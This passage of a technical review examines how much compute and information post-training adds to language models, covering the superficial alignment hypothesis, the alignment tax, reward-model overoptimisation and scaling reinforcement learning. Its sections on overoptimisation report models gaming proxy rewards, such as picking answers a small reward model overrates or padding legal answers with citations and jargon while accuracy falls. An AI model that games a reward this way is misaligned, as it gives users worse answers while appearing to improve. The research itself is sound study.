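The compute half of OpenAI's argument is weak, because 2% of the pretraining compute is still a lot. SFT and RLHF for the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days, more than twice the estimate for pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3. Even the 6 to 11 petaflop/s-days used for preference tuning itself could pretrain a 125-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, enough to take it from random weights to mostly grammatical English.

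Teaching a model a few facts takes far less compute. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of the base model Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning the model on one question about each event raised its accuracy on those questions from 8% to 65%. Its accuracy also rose from 12% to 37% on 100 new questions that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed artist. If each example had about 100 tokens and the model saw it three times, training took about $1.4\times10^{15}$ operations, or a few seconds on one H100 chip.

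OpenAI's point about data is stronger. In pretraining, all the text comes from outside the model. During RLHF, the model writes the answers itself, so the new information is in the scores. The rankings behind those scores contain at most 76 kilobytes of information, which is plenty to teach a habit but too little to teach a language.

### Exam scores before and after RLHF

If RLHF mainly brings out existing abilities, it should have little effect on tests that a base model can already take. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, with gains on some exams and losses on others. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's performance on exams seems to come mainly from pretraining.

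The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions, where a model picks an option instead of writing an answer. It also can't be related to the share of compute that tuning used, because the report doesn't give GPT-4's size or training compute.

On medical questions, however, the base model did 3 to 5% better than the released one across 14 question sets, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Again, there is no sign that tuning added knowledge, but it seems to have made the model a little worse at using its existing knowledge.

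Tuning can also change a model's probabilities without changing its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and significantly less so afterwards.

For example, suppose a base model gives its top option a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. Tuning then multiplies the odds of that option by 7.4, the factor for a reward gap of 2 when $\beta$ is 1. The model's confidence rises to about 95%, but it still picks the same options, so its accuracy stays at 70%. Its probabilities no longer show how likely it is to be wrong.

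RLHF doesn't always make calibration worse. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes a supervised alternative to RLHF, measured calibration on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. RLHF reduced the calibration error of the base model LLaMA from 0.0212 to 0.0162, but it worsened the calibration of a version that had already learned to follow instructions.

### The alignment tax

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that a model tuned only on customers' requests can get worse at other tasks. OpenAI called this the alignment tax. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included some solved examples. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, and BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

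| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: questions that often need arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the likeliest continuation | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Without pretraining text, the RLHF model scored almost 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 13 points below it on translation. Mixing in pretraining text recovered all the lost points on SQuAD and about three-quarters of them on DROP and translation. InstructGPT ended up scoring higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

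A model can score lower on a benchmark without losing the ability being tested. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. With examples, the SFT model matched GPT-3. The examples show that an answer should be very short, such as "25 to 44". If a model writes "The second largest age group was 25 to 44", it is right, but its F1 is only about 50 because two-thirds of its words are not in the expected answer. So a change in how the model phrases its answers probably explains part of the lower score on DROP. That explanation works less well for SQuAD, where the RLHF model trained without added pretraining text was still far behind GPT-3 even with examples.

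OpenAI tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which holds the tuned model closer to the one it started from, would prevent these losses in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The penalty measured divergence from the original GPT-3. Even at 100 times the usual strength, it did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty measures divergence only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly discourage changes in behaviour on other text, whereas training on the pretraining passages does.

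SFT damages old abilities more than reinforcement learning does in some experiments and less in others. When Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics, SFT lowered its average score on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning with a checker left those scores almost unchanged. For InstructGPT, RLHF did more damage than SFT on three of the four tests in the table. Reinforcement learning trained the model on its own answers in both cases, so training this way isn't enough to protect old abilities.

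### Less varied answers

Tuned models also tend to give less varied answers than their base models. Kirk and colleagues measured this for summarisation in 2023, and others have since found it in reasoning and open-ended writing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks the decline in variety through the public checkpoints of Olmo 3, using 13 models, 15 tasks and four measures of diversity.

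The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 go through the same stages on different data. The same preference tuning method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the data used before it. The loss of diversity was in the model's weights and did not come from writing out a chain of reasoning before answering.

This fits the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which variety doesn't have to fall. In the moon-landing example, tuning changes which answer is most common, but the probability is spread about as evenly over the four kinds of answer as before (the entropy is 1.033 nats before tuning and 1.031 after). Variety falls when tuning concentrates the probability on fewer kinds of answer, which depends on the starting model and on which answers get the highest rewards.

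When tuning makes a model's answers less varied, the tuned model can look better or worse than the base model depending on how many attempts are allowed. A model that gives its best answer nearly every time does well with one attempt, but the base model's wider range may be more useful if a user can take many samples and check them.

### Style improves before accuracy

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that tuning teaches a model almost nothing but format and style, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. LIMA, the best-known evidence for it, relied mostly on people's preferences between chat answers, and several critics have argued that such judgements miss too much.

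Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers for their 2023 paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers at first rated the imitations highly, but more careful tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. This is a problem even for evidence that tuning brings out existing abilities, since a judge who likes a model's style may credit it with an ability it doesn't have.

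Raghavendra and colleagues showed that the two measures can differ widely. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of a specific task. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from LIMA.

| Task | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
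| Questions needing two facts (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that answered correctly less than a third as often as the other. Preference tuning on these judgements would teach a model to explain its answers pleasantly even when they are wrong.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on mathematics, code, instruction following and questions needing two facts, with up to 10,000 examples. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

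$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 10, for example, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.26. The curve can describe only a limited range, since accuracy can't go above 100%.

To find out what improved as Llama 3 models were tuned on more examples, researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. After 100 examples, the models had mostly stopped making formatting errors, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the number of examples rose to 1,000 and then to the full training set. This goes against the idea that a few examples are enough to get a model's best performance.

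Their statistical argument is less convincing. For mathematics, the total number of mistakes correlated closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ = 0.98), but almost as closely with formatting errors ($r^2$ = 0.93). Each figure is based on only four versions of the model, so the difference means little. A continued rise in accuracy also doesn't prove that the model was learning to reason from nothing, because more examples may have made it use an existing method more reliably.

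The experiment with news events separates knowledge from the ability to use it. This time the researchers put the relevant event in the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember it. The base model answered 34% of the two-step questions. A version tuned on LIMA's general examples answered 48%, and a version tuned on two-step questions about older facts answered 71%. So general practice at answering questions accounts for some of the gain, but practice at two-step questions adds more.

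All this tuning was supervised, and Raghavendra and colleagues left RLHF to future work. Their results show that the hypothesis is too simple an account of post-training, but they don't show how much preference tuning adds.

### What changing only the output layer can do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from everything else by limiting where a model could change. At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h_t$. Its last layer, a matrix $W$, converts these numbers into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze all of a base model except this layer and trained an adjustment $\Delta W$:

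$$\text{scores}_t=(W+\Delta W)\,h_t$$

Chen and colleagues used distillation to train an adjustment layer that brings the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. The layer doesn't change how the base model relates one token to another, so any improvement must come from choosing different tokens from the same internal numbers. They call what the layer learns superficial knowledge.

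They tested this on Llama 2 and its official chat version:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Harm score (lower is better) | TruthfulQA: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 3.84 | 34% |
| 7B base with adjusted output layer | 14.0% | 1.00 | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 1.00 | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 4.34 | 23% |
| 13B base with adjusted output layer | 22.6% | 1.00 | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 1.00 | 71% |

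The adjustment reproduced all of the improvement in safety and, across the two models, 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA. Tuning the base models on LIMA's examples made them slightly more harmful, so learning to answer like an assistant doesn't by itself teach a model when to refuse.

A change in word choice can help with mathematics because each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. In one problem about buying pastries, the base model added three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the adjusted layer, it began "To find the total cost" and worked out the cost of each kind of pastry, as the chat model did. The first words led it to a method it could already follow. It then made an error adding \$204, \$160 and \$330, getting \$894, while the chat model got the correct total of \$694.

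Chen and colleagues take errors like this as a sign that tuning also improves reasoning and the use of context, which the last layer cannot provide. This is a reasonable explanation for the gap in mathematics, but one example can't establish the cause.

This definition of "superficial" depends on where a change happens, regardless of its size. Changes to the output layer of Llama 2 7B count as superficial, even though that layer has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million weights. A much smaller change elsewhere in the network would count as deep. The chat models were trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the experiment can't show how much of either kind of change came from preference tuning.

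### Measuring the change in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the dispute has lasted because nobody had defined its terms. Supporters of the hypothesis point variously to small training sets, small changes to the weights, and good prompts. Critics show that performance keeps rising with more tuning. To put all this on one scale, they define task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score:

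$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\big\{\mathrm{length}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use a model with weights $\theta$. The program's length counts, but the model's size doesn't. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

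No method can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs of three kinds and kept the best. Some contained a prompt with worked examples. Others contained training data, which the program used to fine-tune the model before answering. The rest contained a trained adapter, such as a LoRA adapter.

Text in these programs takes up little space because the model helps compress it. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Worked examples that look natural to the model therefore add little to a program's length.

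On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Much of that length is probably code, because most of the shortest programs were prompts, and the script for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program was a prompt, the prompt itself took only 654 bits, about as much space as 82 characters of ordinary text.

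A program of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), some 275 times as long as the short program, raised the score by another 6.2 percentage points, to 78.4%. Larger programs brought no substantial further gain. Most of what Olmo 3 needs to solve these problems is therefore easy to reach, though part of the initial jump probably comes from giving the answer in the form the test expects. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT contain at most 610,000 bits, which puts them between the two programs in size.

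This explains how both sides can be right about the evidence. Raghavendra and colleagues found that 100 examples don't bring a model to its best score, which is consistent with the definition because a higher score can need a much longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject Chen and colleagues' test as a measure of superficiality. They trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K and found that other programs were both shorter and more accurate. They see no reason why knowledge that is easy to reach should be reachable by training that layer alone.

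A weakness of this reply is that Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how high its score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Their version of the hypothesis therefore gives a curve of length against performance rather than a yes-or-no answer.

### Post-training makes the programs shorter

The same measure can compare a model at different points in training. When Olmo 3 7B had random weights, the best program scored 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program scored 67.6%, but it took about 5 million bits. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys simple rules such as writing only in lower case, the best score was 68.5% and took about 25 million bits.

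After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved performance very little. The length needed for strong performance therefore fell by a factor of roughly 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach.

The same result can also be read as post-training adding something. If a user no longer has to supply 5 million bits, post-training may have stored the equivalent information in the weights, though 5 million bits is only about 600 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also point out that the post-training data included training material for both tests, which could explain part of the drop.

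Several other features of the method limit what the numbers mean:

- **They are upper bounds.** For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, performance on GSM8K stopped rising only at 50 billion bits, about the size of a full copy of its weights. But the training data takes about 30 million bits. In principle, a program could store that data and repeat the training, so the true figure should be less than a thousandth of the published one.
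- **They leave out shared software.** Code libraries count as part of the computer, so the 545 bytes do not include the software that runs the model.
- **They ignore the work of finding the program.** The researchers could search through many prompts or train on 395,000 mathematics examples, and only the length of the result counts.
- **They ignore running time.** A short program could tell a model to practise for months on problems it makes up itself. The model might learn a great deal, but the task complexity would still be low.

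OpenAI leaves the opposite gap in its argument, because it counts compute but says little about how much information that compute puts into the model. Tuning could have taught the model something even if it used little compute or added little information.

None of these programs used preference tuning. The experiments adapted models with prompts, SFT and adapters, and the post-trained checkpoints had been through every stage of their developers' training. The results therefore concern adaptation in general. They make it plausible that a small set of comparisons could have a large effect, but don't measure that effect.

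In the 2025 paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues count trained parameters instead of bits, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues use. They found that training a very small number of randomly chosen parameters could close much of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. The parameter count also gives an upper bound on bits. At 16 bits each, for example, 100 trained parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. Donoway and colleagues suggest that how performance rises with the number of trained parameters could help tell elicitation from teaching.

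### Three meanings of "the ability was already there"

The claim that a model already had an ability can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: the model sometimes shows the ability when sampled, a prompt can bring it out, or a few added bits of information can bring it out.

Sampling matters most for RLHF, which can reward only answers that the model writes. GPT-3 passes this test on OpenAI's code question, which it answered correctly about half the time. Success within several attempts also predicted how well Bansal and colleagues' models did after reinforcement learning, although whether such training adds reasoning ability is a separate dispute. With enough attempts, though, the test becomes too easy. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time.

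A prompt gives stronger evidence, because it has to work on questions that its author hasn't seen. URIAL's prompt did this for ordinary chat with three examples. A failed prompt shows much less, since a better one might work. A prompt can also supply what the model lacks. Llama 3 could answer questions about events after its training cutoff when the prompt described them, even though it hadn't known about them before.

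A short prompt is a short program, so a few bits are enough to bring out any ability it elicits. Finding a correct answer through repeated sampling doesn't guarantee that a few bits are enough. Suppose a model solves each of a thousand problems once in 32 attempts. Specifying the correct attempt takes 5 bits per problem, or 5,000 bits for all of them. That is longer than the program that raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and those bits don't help with new problems. A short program works only if the problems have something in common that the model can already use.

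Facts and habits also differ in how much information it takes to teach them. Each news event not covered in Llama 3's training requires additional bits, so teaching it a thousand events takes roughly ten times as much information as teaching it a hundred. Teaching a model to answer requests, or to write out its working, can take the same few bits however many prompts it later receives. Because human comparisons supply little information, preference tuning teaches habits well but facts poorly.

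## What happens when more compute is spent?

Past a certain point, further training on the same set of human comparisons makes a model's answers worse. This probably helps explain why preference tuning takes so little compute.

As training continues, the model more often gives answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

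### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, because people would have to rate answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward.

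Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each small reward model, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the large one. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, treated as the true reward, rose, levelled off and then fell.

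One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter reward model picked as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Answer picked | Small model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
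| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small reward model scored the tornado much higher than the sponge. The large one scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so its scores aren't perfect either. The comparison between the two models still holds, but the experiment leaves out another source of error, which is the gap between what people mark as better and what they actually want. Results for single questions are also erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

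### Where the true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote the true reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n it follows

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The starting model has a reward of zero. Roughly speaking, $\alpha$ measures how fast the true reward climbs at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors drag it down later. The values of both differ between the two methods. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.)

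The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The score peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which one chart caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score. At twice this distance, the gain is back to zero.

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which gives

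$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, a slightly better reward model can move the peak a long way. For example, with the made-up values $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the true reward peaks at 0.90, when the divergence is 20 nats. If $\beta$ falls to 0.15, the peak rises to 1.55 and moves to 106 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fits well over the range they measured, but it can't be right near the start, where its slope approaches infinity.

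Random error in the reward model would not by itself make the true reward fall. If the model's score is the true reward plus noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width, the true reward keeps rising, but half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training pairs, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

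### Better reward models and more comparisons

In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With a larger reward model, true reward therefore peaked higher and at a greater divergence. The language model's size had less influence. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

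More comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly than they did with reward-model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found that training longer on the same comparisons did almost nothing to make up for having too few. Loss on held-out pairs, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same compute as the four passes, brought it down to 0.655.

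A KL penalty did not raise the peak in these experiments. It had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training should work better. A developer can have people judge the tuned model's new answers, fit a new reward model to those judgements, and continue. Gao and colleagues work out what happens over $k$ such rounds if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up:

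$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Setting the slope to zero again gives a peak $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far away, so each round adds as much height and distance as the first. Neither assumption can hold forever, and Gao and colleagues didn't test them, but the formula shows that a developer would need more judgements as well as more compute to keep gaining from preference tuning.

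Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that contains both quantities. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a developer with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

on average. Here $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, further movement from the starting model can't raise the limit, and only more comparisons can. They raise it slowly, because doubling their number adds at most 0.69 to the logarithm. For the 1.2 million pairs that OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT could contain, the logarithm is at most 14.7.

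To test this, Aouad and colleagues again used a large reward model, now with 70 billion parameters, in place of people. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each to choose among 8,192 answers to every test prompt. The best true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. The exact form is uncertain, because $\log M$ fit that model almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained realistic noise. On either curve, the second hundred thousand comparisons raise the reward much less than the first hundred thousand.

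Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model against their reward models, so their limit on $K$ is a poor stopping rule for RLHF. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning had to diverge much further from the initial model than best-of-n did to reach the same true reward.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also be over-optimized. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods like it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* and, according to Aouad and colleagues, found the same rise and fall.

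### More RLHF on real benchmarks

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) measured how extra compute affects benchmark scores. They trained more than 20 models from Zhipu AI's GLM family. Their reward models learned from human preferences on chat and from right-or-wrong labels on mathematics and code, so the study falls between RLHF and verifiable-reward RL. The table shows averages over five tests for a language model with 9 billion parameters.

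| Reward model | Answers per prompt in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 |

With the larger reward model, four times as many answers added 0.1 points. Training on more prompts didn't help much either. The reward rose steadily, but scores in mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. On a test of chat quality, training with 16 answers per prompt made the model clearly worse, and the smaller reward model gave better results than the larger one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the human preferences.

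Larger language models also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the language model grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found the same tendency. In both studies the reward model stayed the same while the language model grew, so part of the decline may be only because a weaker reward model can do little to improve a strong language model.

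Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF uses extra compute less efficiently than pretraining does. They had more success adding new questions to the reward model's training data, which improved its ability to pick the best of several answers in mathematics almost linearly. More data for the language model itself can do harm. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the researchers raised the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% and 50%, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

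### When a program checks the answer

A program that checks a model's arithmetic against the right answer is as accurate after a million training steps as after ten. Verifiable-reward RL can therefore continue long after a reward model would have become misleading. Once the model solves a problem every time, it learns nothing more from it because all its answers earn the same reward, but the developer can replace the problem with a harder one.

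All this depends on the reward measuring correctness. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small run on legal questions in which the reward was only a stand-in for the right answer. Accuracy fell by 43 points on 320 test questions, while the answers grew by 86 words and filled up with citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, even though the model's divergence from the starting model was less than 0.01 nats.

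Developers have found uses for much more compute when rewards can be checked. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 0.2% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and listed underspending on post-training among the main weaknesses of open models. DeepSeek built over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to train the model as a tool-using agent.

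The Allen Institute also used more compute for Olmo 3.1 Think, continuing the larger model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues write that the extra training improved performance. It took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 11 to 12% of the pretraining GPU-hours calculated from the days and GPUs they report. Its share of pretraining operations is probably smaller, about 4% if the chips were used as inefficiently as in EngGPT2's post-training. The extra training took about 146 times as many GPU-hours as the final DPO run for the Instruct version.

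Some developers report using at least as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model built by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, with more compute used for post-training than for pretraining the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, which starts from another developer's open model, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to "additional training and RL". That share may include continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, since Composer 2 had a phase of continued pretraining on code. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining.

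These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and they give no operation counts that an outsider could check. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 doesn't even give a percentage.

### How to divide compute between pretraining and RL

If both stages keep improving a model, a developer has to decide how much to spend on each. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where models can be small and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only when it got every move right.

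They trained 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and found that the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt followed

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$L$ is the prediction error after pretraining, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute for reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount of that compute. When $C_{\text{RL}} = C_{\text{ref}}$, the second term is zero and the score is $f(L)$. Every tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$ adds $g$ to the score.

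Pretraining appears in the formula twice. A lower prediction error goes with a higher score, and more pretraining tokens go with a larger $g$, so reinforcement learning works faster on a better-trained model. Sasha Rush of Cursor reports something similar for a commercial model in *A technical report on Composer 2*, where lowering the pretraining loss improved performance after reinforcement learning.

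A simplified version shows how the best split comes about. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining adds $a$ to the score, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds $b$, and both numbers are constant. At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other makes no difference, which requires $a/C_{\text{pre}}=b/C_{\text{RL}}$. The share for reinforcement learning is then

$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pre}}+C_{\text{RL}}}=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

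If $a$ is four times $b$, the best share is 20%. In the chess models, the balance shifted as budgets grew, because pretraining brought diminishing returns and $g$ increased. Shen and colleagues calculate that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is.

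These percentages come from a fitted formula and apply to chess puzzles with a perfect checker. The formula describes only training before scores begin to level off. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Longer pretraining was again associated with higher scores after reinforcement learning and with faster improvement, but because they tested only one model size, they couldn't show how the best split changes with size.

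When a score rises with the logarithm of compute, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If reinforcement learning (RL) uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing RL compute tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued on similar grounds that progress from scaling up RL will slow.

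### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Shen and colleagues' law predicts success at the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. To find out, they let both models try each problem many times and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

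$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Consider a test with only two problems:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 78% | nearly 100% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The tuned model does far better than the base model with one attempt. With 16 attempts, the base model does better, because the tuned model no longer uses an approach that occasionally solved problem B.

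Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, Yue's team found that base models matched or beat their tuned versions when $k$ was large, and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens reasoning that the base model already prefers. On this view, a developer who wants new abilities should put more compute into pretraining.

Two other papers from 2025 dispute the conclusion. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues trained for much longer and on more varied tasks, and found problems that the tuned model solved and the base model never did, however many attempts it had. So the earlier runs may have been too short. Wen and colleagues questioned the measure, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, the tuned models kept their lead.

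Wen and colleagues' objection matters most when $k$ is large. Even on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Base models don't guess at random, but some of the correct answers they reach only after many attempts probably involve luck.

In chess, Shen and colleagues could compare the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that already ranked among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that already ranked first. Both changes can happen in the same run, so pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. Spending compute on more pretraining often improved pass@16 more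 than spending it on reinforcement learning.

This doesn't settle whether the moves were new to the model. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 samples 48% of the time, so repeated sampling could have found many of the "nearly absent" moves. Even a move that never turned up could have had a nonzero probability, however many samples were taken. For users, the more practical difference is that repeated sampling helps only if something can pick out the right answer. Raising a solution's probability from one in a thousand to one in two makes it usable without a checker, whether or not the solution was new to the model.

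### What remains of the small fraction

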